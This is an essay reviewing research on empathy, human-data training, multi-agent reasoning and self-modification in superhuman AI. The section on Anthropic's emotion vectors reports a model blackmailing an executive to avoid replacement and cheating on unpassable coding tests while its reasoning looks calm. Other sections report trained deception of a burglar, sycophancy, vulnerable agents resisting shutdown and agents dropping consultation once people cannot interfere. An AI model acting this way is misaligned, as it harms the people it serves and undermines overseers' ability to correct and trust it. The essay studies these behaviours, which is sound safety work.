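### A narrow spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom accepts that people need to care about each other, but thinks affective empathy is a bad way to do it. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People tend to point it at those who are near, attractive or similar to them.

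One of his examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Students read about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who needed it more but whose names and stories the students were not given. About three-quarters of the students asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

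Bloom also relies on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to many anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But the effect may be weak. A 2016 analysis of many such studies by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found only a very small effect, and a large 2023 repeat of the Rokia experiment found none.

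Empathy's insensitivity to the number of victims would matter more than its favouritism in a decision about gene drives. If an agent's distress grows with the square root of the number of victims, a hundred deaths feel only ten times as bad as one. Given a choice between one certain death and a 2 percent risk of a hundred deaths, the agent would feel 1 unit of distress at the certain death and 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 at the risk. It would therefore take the risk, which kills two people on average instead of one.

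Bloom would rather people used compassion guided by reasoning. Some research by Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki supports distinguishing compassion from shared feeling. Volunteers who practised sharing the pain of people in distressing films felt worse, but later compassion training improved their mood without making them indifferent.

In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students watched a woman they knew as Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. When they were free to leave instead, 91 percent of those who thought Elaine was like them offered, compared with 18 percent of those who thought she was different. When they would have had to keep watching, the figures were 82 and 64 percent. Batson concluded that some students mainly wanted to end their own discomfort, and leaving did that as well as helping. Others wanted Elaine to stop suffering,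 which leaving wouldn't achieve. Each group had only eleven students, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to build empathy into a machine.

Critics of Bloom reply that people can choose whom they empathize with. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found in 2011 that only people who expected to be asked for money felt less for eight suffering children than for one. They may have held back their feelings to avoid the expense. Another reply is that people would never begin to care about others without first feeling what they feel. Psychopathy seems to support this, but Bloom points to a 2014 analysis by David Vachon and colleagues in which differences in empathy explained only about 1 percent of the differences in aggression between people.

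A superhuman agent's empathy might not have a spotlight, because the spotlight comes partly from limited attention. If the agent could share the feelings of every parent in a country and add them up correctly, it would not favour the one it had just met. Its affective empathy would then lead to much the same choices as impartial compassion, and Bloom's main objection would not apply.

### Machines with something to lose

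The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think an artificial agent would need a body it could lose before it could feel anything. They believe feelings evolved to help living things with homeostasis, which means keeping their temperature, chemistry and energy within the narrow limits they need. In their 2019 proposal, reported in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they suggest building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that the robots have to monitor their own condition and find ways to preserve it.

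They acknowledge that a robot that protects itself might threaten people. They propose connecting the robot's feelings to people's feelings, so that it follows two rules: feel good, and feel empathy. Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others developed this idea in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), arguing that AI with cognitive empathy alone could behave like a psychopath, and that real empathy requires an agent that can itself be harmed.

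*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested part of this in simulations modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which can't reach any itself. At every step, a fed agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry, and it then stays hungry until it eats. The simulation ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

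The Possessor learns by trial and error to reduce a quantity called its drive, which is about 2.9 units higher when it is hungry. Yoshida and Man gave it different kinds of empathy in different runs. With cognitive empathy, it could see whether the Partner was hungry. With affective empathy, half of the Partner's drive was added to its own:

D = D<sub>Possessor</sub> + 0.5 × D<sub>Partner</sub>

The Possessor rarely passed food when it had no empathy or only cognitive empathy. Cognitive empathy let it see the Partner's hunger but gave it no reason to act, since there was no separate penalty for the simulation ending. With only affective empathy, the Possessor kept both agents alive for long periods, but it passed food far more often than necessary because it couldn't see when the Partner was hungry. With both kinds, it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

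A fed Possessor that looks one step ahead will share food with a hungry Partner if the coupling, the weight it places on the Partner's drive, is above 0.1. Passing the food exposes the Possessor to a 10 percent chance of hunger, which raises its own drive by 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29 units on average. Feeding the Partner lowers the Partner's drive by 2.9 units, and the Possessor's benefit is that reduction multiplied by the weight. At a weight of 0.5, the benefit is about five times the expected increase in the Possessor's own drive.

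The pattern was the same when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of squares, and when both agents moved freely in a field. In the field, an agent that ran low on energy or had a random accident could not move until the other fed it. Agents without affective empathy didn't learn to rescue each other, even though each might later need rescuing itself. Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the work, also reported these results.

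The 2025 version adds a more realistic test. The Possessor can't observe the Partner's condition directly and must infer it from a display, comparable to a facial expression. It first learns how its own displays relate to its own hunger, then reads the Partner's displays the same way. In the row of squares, both agents survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps when the Possessor had affective empathy and had learned to read displays. With cognitive empathy alone, they survived for about 350 steps.

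This method works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents identical ways of expressing hunger. An AI system with no body has no grimace of its own to learn from, so it would have to learn what a human grimace means by observing people, as language models already do to some extent.

The larger problem is that the simulations don't test whether an agent must be vulnerable to care. Every simulated agent was vulnerable, and the designers wrote the Partner's welfare into the reward of the agents that helped. An agent that never got hungry and aimed only to keep the Partner fed would have even more reason to pass food, because it would never need any itself. The results support the distinction between information and motivation, but they don't show that shared feeling plays a special role.

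Vulnerability also gives an agent a reason to resist its owners. At a weight of 0.5, a robot that would lose 10 units by being switched off should accept this only if people gain more than 20. As Bostrom argues, almost any agent has an instrumental reason to stay in existence, but a vulnerable agent also has a reason that remains when its survival no longer helps with anything else. On the other hand, a homeostatic agent can have enough of a resource. In the simulations with moving agents, too much energy raised an agent's drive just as too little did, so it would have no use for endless food.

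Coupled feelings can also encourage the wrong kind of help, as they did for the students who left Elaine. The Possessor could not look away from its Partner, but a more capable agent might alter its own perception so that every face appeared content, or drug people so that they looked content, as in Loosemore's dopamine example. Both would reduce the agent's distress, but an agent that cared about people's welfare would have no reason to do either.

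### Prosocial circuits and maternal instincts

Other proposals would copy whatever makes people kind without copying their vulnerable bodies. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a 2022 post in the same spirit as Steven Byrnes's work on human social drives, notes that many plans for safe AI rely on human judges. Few people would accept a psychopath as the judge, which suggests that people trust human judges because of particular processes in the judges' brains. The post proposes identifying these processes and building them into AI.

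The post addresses the objection that human morality is full of jealousy, short-sightedness and overconfidence. Designers might leave out envy, but some bad traits could be hard to separate from good ones. For example, an agent that loves its neighbour may also hate whoever kills the neighbour. The post's main reply is that people can notice and correct these faults, and that this ability might be the most important one to copy.

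Another objection is that human values could become dangerous in a much more intelligent mind. The post's author replies that more intelligent people are not noticeably less kind than others. This is weak evidence about superhuman agents, because even the most intelligent person depends on other people. A commenter asked whether human kindness is stable only because people have always lived among others of roughly equal power. The author replied that they had not thought much about this. Another commenter mentioned the saying that power corrupts and suggested using simulations to find where social instincts stop working.

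The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has tried to find a case in which kindness survives unequal power. At a conference in August 2025, he said that AI companies should give their models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain more control, so he thinks people won't be able to keep it submissive. The only example he could give of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother (Fortune, 2025). He argued that caring AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

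The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called this the wrong way to frame the problem and argued for "human-centered AI", according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. The example of a mother and baby does show that concern for a weaker party can survive a large difference in power, which Hume's argument also allowed. But mothers care most about their own children, so an AI would need to care more widely than a mother does. Mothers also decide nearly everything for their babies. A maternal system might release the gene drive over the villagers' objections for their own good, as a mother has a screaming child vaccinated.

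### Warmth and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured what happens when language models are trained to appear empathetic. They had GPT-4o rewrite a chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

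Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 12.1 when users expressed both an emotion and a false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model offered sympathy and agreed.

To find out whether any extra training would have this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on one. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

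Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 similar conversations, some with the original replies, some with warm ones and some with a tone that suited the topic. They then repeated the training for the warm and suited versions with 4,803 examples closer to the tests. One test measured honesty, meaning whether a model's statements under pressure matched the beliefs it otherwise expressed.

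| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Conversations, original tone | 34% | 63% | 42% |
| Conversations, warm | 42% | 65% | 57% |
| Conversations, tone suited to topic | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Test-like examples, warm | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Test-like examples, tone suited to topic | 42% | 51% | 62% |

Training on the original replies did at least as much damage as training on warm ones, so warmth can't explain all of the damage. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between casual conversations and the test questions. But training on test-like examples should have reduced that mismatch, and the warm versions of all three models still became less honest. The models with a suited tone were more honest than the warm ones in every comparison, although some of the gaps are small for a test with only 125 questions.

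The two teams may both be right about the models they studied. Shi and colleagues used only small models, which seem to be harmed more by any extra training. The cold-trained models that kept their accuracy were much larger. The results suggest that warmth does harm when a model applies it in every situation. A model with enough cognitive empathy to distinguish when a frightened person needs comfort from when they need a correction would avoid much of this harm.

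Emotional messages can lower a model's accuracy even if it hasn't been trained to be warm. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions. Without warmth training, the Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 percent, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering the question. But the same remarks made all the tested models more honest.

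Warmth in these experiments is a style of writing. A caring doctor would tell a patient that a treatment doesn't work, however sad the patient was. The experiments are therefore a reason not to confuse a caring manner with compassion, but they don't show that compassion makes decisions worse.

### Treating others like oneself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to change how models represent other people rather than how models talk to them. Some of the same brain areas respond when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. This overlap is greater in people who have made extreme sacrifices for strangers and smaller in people with psychopathic traits. The team therefore trained models to make their internal activity on a sentence about someone else more like their activity on the same sentence about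 themselves.

The main test is a scenario in which the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Before training, when Bob asked where the object was, the models often sent him to the other room, which held a cheap one. Asking them to be honest made almost no difference. After training, the share of deceptive answers fell from 74 to 17 percent in Mistral-7B, from 100 to 9 percent in Gemma-2-27B and from 100 to 3 percent in CalmeRys-78B. The two larger models lost a little general ability.

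The team also tried scenarios that were less like the training examples. In a treasure hunt, both larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him almost every time. In a task about finding a key to escape from a room, Mistral's deception rate fell only from 99 to 59 percent.

The training may have taught something simpler than honesty. It pushed a model to treat "which room would you suggest to Bob?" like "which room would you suggest to yourself?", and the natural answer to the second question is the room with the expensive object. The models could still usually tell Bob's perspective from their own. When Bob had seen an object in a different place, at least 95 percent of the time they correctly said where he would think it was. Mike Vaiana, a co-author of the paper, replied to a critic that the team claimed only that deception fell compared with the original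 models, not that the method worked better than others.

Overlap would also be a poor guide when people want different things. A system that can't catch malaria and has no home near the release site would misjudge the villagers if it assumed they shared its priorities. The villagers need it to understand accurately how they differ from it and to have a reason to care.

### Desperate, calm and loving

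*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026 by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, gives direct evidence that emotion-like processes can change a model's decisions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. They identified the pattern of activity, or vector, distinctive to each emotion, which they could then strengthen or weaken while the model did something else.

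The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector grew stronger as the team raised the dose to dangerous levels and changed nothing else in the message. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, stresses that this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

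In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. The released version almost never blackmails him, but it also tends to recognise that it is being tested.

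Results on programming tasks were similar. The team gave the model tests that it could pass only by cheating. As they moved the "desperate" vector from its weakest setting to its strongest, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. In some cases, the model's written reasoning stayed composed while it cheated, so readers would have seen no warning. This supports the worry that a vulnerable machine, with something like fear for its own survival, may take desperate measures to protect itself.

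Strengthening the "loving" vector made the model more sycophantic. When asked about paintings that supposedly predicted disasters, the model normally suggested a way to test the idea, but with the stronger vector it called the paintings a profound gift. Weakening the vector made the model more accurate but blunter. This is useful evidence in the dispute about warmth training because changing a vector involves no new training data, so the results can't come from a mismatch between that data and the tests.

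No single setting was best for everything. Strengthening "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but increased sycophancy. Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Anthropic suggests monitoring vectors such as "desperate" for early signs of trouble, and warns that training models to hide emotional expressions might only teach them to conceal their internal states. The emotions that helped most in these tests concerned the model's own situation and did not include sharing a user's distress.

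### What a better model of people can't replace

Understanding people and seeming friendly can help an agent with almost any goal. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmer negotiators were more successful, particularly at reaching deals, while dominant ones got more for themselves in the deals they made. The scores measured what the instructions emphasised, so a negotiator could do well by being pleasant to its partners without caring what happened to them.

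A superhuman agent could probably get this advantage of empathy without sharing anyone's feelings. People imagine themselves in another person's position partly because they can't calculate what that person will do. An agent with a good enough model of people wouldn't need to do this, just as a capable agent can investigate without feeling curious.

Motivation is different because it changes how much information is worth to the system. Suppose the malaria system can release the mosquitoes quickly, which is worth 10 units in prevented illness, or consult the villages first, which is worth 5 because of the delay. A quick release will cause either 2 or 16 units of fear, with equal probability. If the system counts only illness, it will release quickly however afraid the villagers are, so learning about their fear is worth nothing to it. If it gives fear full weight, a quick release is worth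 only 1 unit on average, so without more information it will consult, which is worth 5. If it can find out how afraid people are before deciding, it can release quickly when the fear is mild, which is worth 8, and consult when it is severe, which is worth 5. The average is 6.5, so the information is worth 1.5 units.

A system that doesn't care about people's fear may still want to know about it if frightened people can interfere with its plans. If badly frightened villagers would destroy equipment and reduce the system's payoff by 6 units, a quick release in those villages would be worth only 4, so the system would do better to consult them. But once it had equipment they couldn't reach, it would stop asking how they felt, while a system that cared about them would still want to know.

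## Do superhuman systems decide better when they learn from people and reason in groups?

Villagers know where water collects after rain and which households will let a field team in, so even a system with no concern for them could learn from them. It is less clear that a superhuman system has to learn from people, because the Go program AlphaGo became stronger when its designers stopped training it on games played by people.

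The Go program AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) then described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. Its neural network learned to predict who would win and which moves the program would choose after searching ahead. Better predictions improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

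Go suits this method unusually well. Both players see the whole board and the rules settle who has won, so a program can play itself without limit and score every game reliably. The players' interests are also exactly opposed. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that in a finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. A program that finds such a strategy doesn't need to learn how people play. Real programs can fall short of such a strategy, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed.

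*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show that a program that plans for perfect play loses nothing when an opponent makes a mistake, but can do very badly when a partner does. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that would earn it 3 points if its opponent played well. The opponent makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The program chooses a move that would earn them 8 if its partner played well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

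### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve as much onion soup as they can. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate them. One program then practised with this imitation human, while others practised only with copies of themselves or with a group of similar programs.

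The programs that had practised with each other scored very highly together. When the team paired them with a second imitation human, built from separate recordings, they struggled to match a program that merely copied people. The program that had practised with an imitation human did much better.

Sixty people then played with one type of program each. The program with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because real people adapted to their partners. In one kitchen, the self-trained program used only the top pot. It waited for its partner to serve from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one.

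The human recordings may have helped only by making practice more varied, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A later paper, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), gives this some support. It tested a program that had learned to work with a range of conventions. In one kitchen, 25 people scored higher on average with this program than people did with an expert human partner.

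A program that has practised with varied partners can still fail to cooperate with a person who wants something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program that practised a cooking game with partners that made onion soup in different ways, all trying to maximise the standard score. When a person collected only tomatoes, the program still added onions, which made the soup worthless. More practice with the same partners would not have helped, because none of them avoided onions.

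### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Players often need support from each other's units, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves alone.

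Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it took 78 percent of the points against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. Players choose their orders without seeing each other's, so self-play can succeed without perfect information. However, a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90 percent of the time.

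With seven equally good players, each scores 14.3 percent on average. A single DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11 percent, and a single SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1 percent. Both fell below 14.3 percent when the other players followed different conventions.

DORA had trouble with another AI's conventions as well as with human ones. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random start, and each version scored only 3 to 8 percent in games with six copies of the other. Many conventions are arbitrary, like which side of the road to drive on, so two superhuman agents that each trained alone might also cooperate badly.

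In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced a program called Diplodocus, which combines self-play with a penalty for straying from a model of human play. A player with this penalty maximises

expected points − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the player's probability of choosing each move, τ is the human model's probability, and λ sets the size of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. If each move a has a known value Q(a), the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

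τ(a) × e<sup>Q(a)/λ</sup>

Suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, and B is worth 0.1 points more. The player chooses B about 23 percent of the time when λ is 0.1, and more than 99.9 percent of the time when λ is 0.01.

When Diplodocus plans, it assumes that players differ in how closely they follow the human model. It represents this by sampling values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, where a smaller value means following the model less closely. After the first turn, it chooses its own move using the smallest value. During a game, Diplodocus therefore uses the human model mainly to predict what other players will do, and the model barely restricts its own moves.

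Four programs played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The ranks include only the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Program | How it trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for straying from human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a much weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
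| BRBot | Against players that copied the human model exactly | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors, which is much harder to explain by chance. Later in 2022, Meta's program Cicero combined similar planning with a language model to negotiate with people in English.

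These programs were built when game-playing systems often began with no knowledge of people. Today's language models learn from human writing first, so they pick up many human conventions before any training by trial and error. When developers train models on human ratings, they often add a KL penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its earlier version. Newer systems therefore mostly combine human data with further practice, as Diplodocus did, instead of starting from nothing like AlphaGo Zero.

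### Staying within what people might do

Staying close to human behaviour might also make a powerful system safer. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

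This limits the harm it can do even if its ranking is badly wrong. Restricting the choice to the top fraction multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces all the others to zero. If c(a) is the harm from an action, and is never negative, then

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary human choice

For the top 1 percent, the limit is a hundred times the human level. Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans that entomologists might propose against malaria would cause an ecological disaster. In the worst case, the malaria system overrates all of these plans and puts them in the top 1 percent. A quantilizer would then pick a disastrous plan one time in 1,000, while a system that always took the highest-rated plan might pick one every time.

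The limit is useful when people seldom cause disasters and one of their better plans would be good enough. For a quantilizer using the top 1 percent of human plans, the limit would allow a 50 percent chance of disaster if one human plan in 200 were disastrous, and would rule out nothing if one in 100 were. The same arithmetic limits the benefits. If only one human plan in a million would eradicate malaria, this quantilizer would choose it at most one time in 10,000. To make it choose that plan reliably, designers would have to narrow the selection to the top millionth of plans and accept up to a million times the ordinary harm.

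Taylor also shows that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and people take each step one time in 100. People would cause the disaster one time in a million, but a quantilizer that chose each step separately from the top 1 percent could take all three every time. If it chose from the top 1 percent of complete plans instead, it would cause the disaster at most one time in 10,000.

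The comparison with people is also less reassuring for a superhuman system, because nobody has had its powers. We can't tell from human records how often people able to release a gene drive across a continent would cause a disaster by doing so. The total risk grows with the number of systems able to act, as in the unilateralist's curse.

A KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer, because only the quantilizer caps the largest ratio between the agent's probability of an action and the human one. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of distance measures that includes both KL divergence, which averages over actions, and a measure that depends only on that largest ratio. If people make a move one time in a million and a system with a KL penalty and λ at 0.01 wrongly believes the move is worth 0.2 points more than the usual one, it will make the rare move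 99.8 percent of the time. A 1 percent quantilizer with the same belief would make it at most one time in 10,000.

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. One approximation is to have a model that imitates people write a hundred plans, and then choose the one that looks best. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the hundred, so its chance of being chosen is at most a hundred times its chance of being written on any one attempt. But this limit protects people only if the model imitates them accurately, including in how often it writes rare and dangerous plans.

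### Several voices in one model

People also improve each other's reasoning by disagreeing. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people give reasons to others and judge the reasons others give them. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that some language models have learned to do something similar on their own.

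The researchers gave 8,262 problems to ordinary language models and to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They then used another model to detect signs of conversation in the written reasoning, such as a question followed by an answer, or an objection like "wait, that can't be right". The reasoning models produced far more of these signs than the ordinary models, even in texts of similar length, and produced more of them on harder problems.

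This doesn't show that inner debate improves the answers, since the same training could have produced both. To test for cause, the researchers changed the internal activity of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 as it solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent and increased inner debate. Suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8 percent.

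Strengthening randomly chosen patterns helped less, although patterns linked to conversation beat unrelated ones by about 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the surprise pattern affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that the model needs several voices, because surprise might simply make it check its work. With the surprise pattern strengthened, the model checked its results nearly six more times per puzzle. The team attributes only about a fifth of the improvement to checking and similar habits, but their statistical analysis covers only the habits they measured.

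In another experiment, the team trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then rewarded the models for right answers. After 40 steps of the reward stage, a Qwen model that had started with dialogues solved about 38 percent of the puzzles, and one that had started with monologues solved 28 percent. For Llama models, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

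A Qwen model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the one that had started with dialogues. It developed conversational habits during training, although nobody rewarded them directly. After about 160 training steps, it learned to reach answers with fewer changes of perspective. Debate may therefore help a model most while it is still learning to solve a kind of problem. The training experiments used only models with 3 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles and false headlines, so they provide little evidence of how much a superhuman system would gain.

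If the effect extends to such systems, an agent could get some of the benefits of a group without consulting anyone. But its voices could make the same mistakes, as copies of one system can. They also couldn't supply a fact the agent lacks, such as that the villagers drained a pond last week.

### Teams of agents

Developers can also have several copies of a model work together, each with its own instructions and memory. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and a similar amount of computation. The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. The percentages here are relative, so a rise from 30 percent of tasks completed to about 54 percent would be an 80.8 percent gain. On a planning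 task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent.

A calculation suggests why the type of task matters so much. If each of five agents has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a document, the chance that at least one finds it is 83 percent. In a sequential task, the agents have to pass on what they know. If each handover has a 5 percent chance of losing something essential, the chance of keeping everything through ten handovers is only 60 percent.

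A more capable agent also gains less from a team. If one agent finds the document 90 percent of the time, four more can add at most 10 percentage points. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents generally stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 percent of the tasks. Errors multiplied more in teams whose members worked separately than in teams with a coordinator that could check their work.

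*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45 percent rule on customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Each team had one agent that talked to a simulated customer, one that used the company's database and one that advised on policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, the teams' success rate averaged 28 percentage points below that of single agents. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. When the limit on how much the agents could write was removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text.

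Yang and Shi acknowledge that these teams had a serious flaw. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent did not exactly follow about three-quarters of the instructions it received for changes. The study is therefore better evidence against this design than against teams in general. But Yang and Shi also review comparisons that take computation into account, and these often favour single agents. In one, automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer.

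Human groups have an advantage over these teams because their members start with different knowledge. A villager, an entomologist and a regulator each learn something new by talking to the others. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, and splitting a task between them creates gaps that they have to fill by sending messages.

A team also needs a way to recognise its best answer. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents share their progress as they work, and by default the team gives the answer of the agent that reports the most confidence. If the agents are badly calibrated, this rule may favour the most overconfident one.

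### When others stop being part of the problem

A system needs to learn people's conventions only while people still have a part in the work. Suppose the malaria system and some villagers are treating ponds together, and they get nothing done if they start at opposite ends of the valley. Starting together at the river is worth 10 units, and starting together at the road is worth 11. If the villagers will start at the road with probability p, the system should start there only if 11p is more than 10(1 − p), or p is above about 48 percent, so it gains from learning the villagers' habits. Once it has enough machines to treat every pond itself, it can start at the road whatever the villagers do.

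Other superhuman agents might then replace the villagers as its partners. The two separately trained DORAs suggest that such agents would also have to learn each other's conventions, which would be a reason for them to integrate socially with each other but not with people.

If the system's goal includes people's welfare, it has to consider them even when it doesn't need their help. AlphaGo Zero could ignore people because the rules of Go define winning, but no such rules determine whether saving a thousand lives justifies a release that a village has refused. The system has to find out from people what they want, as with the cook who wanted tomatoes, and their wishes may change, partly in response to what it does.

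None of these experiments gives a superhuman agent a reason to value depending on others for its own sake. Many people do value this, and would rather make a decision with their neighbours than accept a slightly better one from outside. A system that cared about what these people value would have a reason to include them in the decision, even if it expected to learn nothing from them.

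## Would these traits last in an agent that can change itself?

A system that valued making decisions with people would keep consulting them even when it had nothing to learn from them. But a superhuman agent may be able to rewrite its code, retrain itself or build a successor, and its current traits will then last only if it chooses to keep them.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents able to improve themselves will tend to correct what they see as errors, because errors waste resources that could serve their goals. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It might pay a small fee for each swap and end up where it started with less money, so it has a reason to change these preferences. Bostrom described an opposing tendency, which is that an agent will usually try to keep its final goals. It judges any change to itself by its current goals, and a future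 self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. It has no such reason to keep a means of achieving them once it finds a better one.

Whether a trait counts as an error therefore depends on the agent's goals. In the earlier example, releasing the mosquitoes quickly was worth 10 units in prevented illness, and consulting the villages first was worth 5. A system that also cared about the villagers' fear got 6.5 units on average if it could find out how afraid they were. If it deleted this concern, its future self would always release quickly, which its present self values at only 1 unit, so it will keep the concern.

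Now suppose a system cares only about preventing illness but picked up during training a habit of consulting badly frightened villages. With the habit, it prevents 7.5 units of illness on average instead of 10, so it will remove the habit as soon as it can. Until then, the two systems behave identically.

The table applies this reasoning to each trait.

| Trait | If the agent has it only as a means | If the agent values it for its own sake |
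|---|---|---|
| Fallibility | Corrects the errors it can find | Unlikely to value errors as such |
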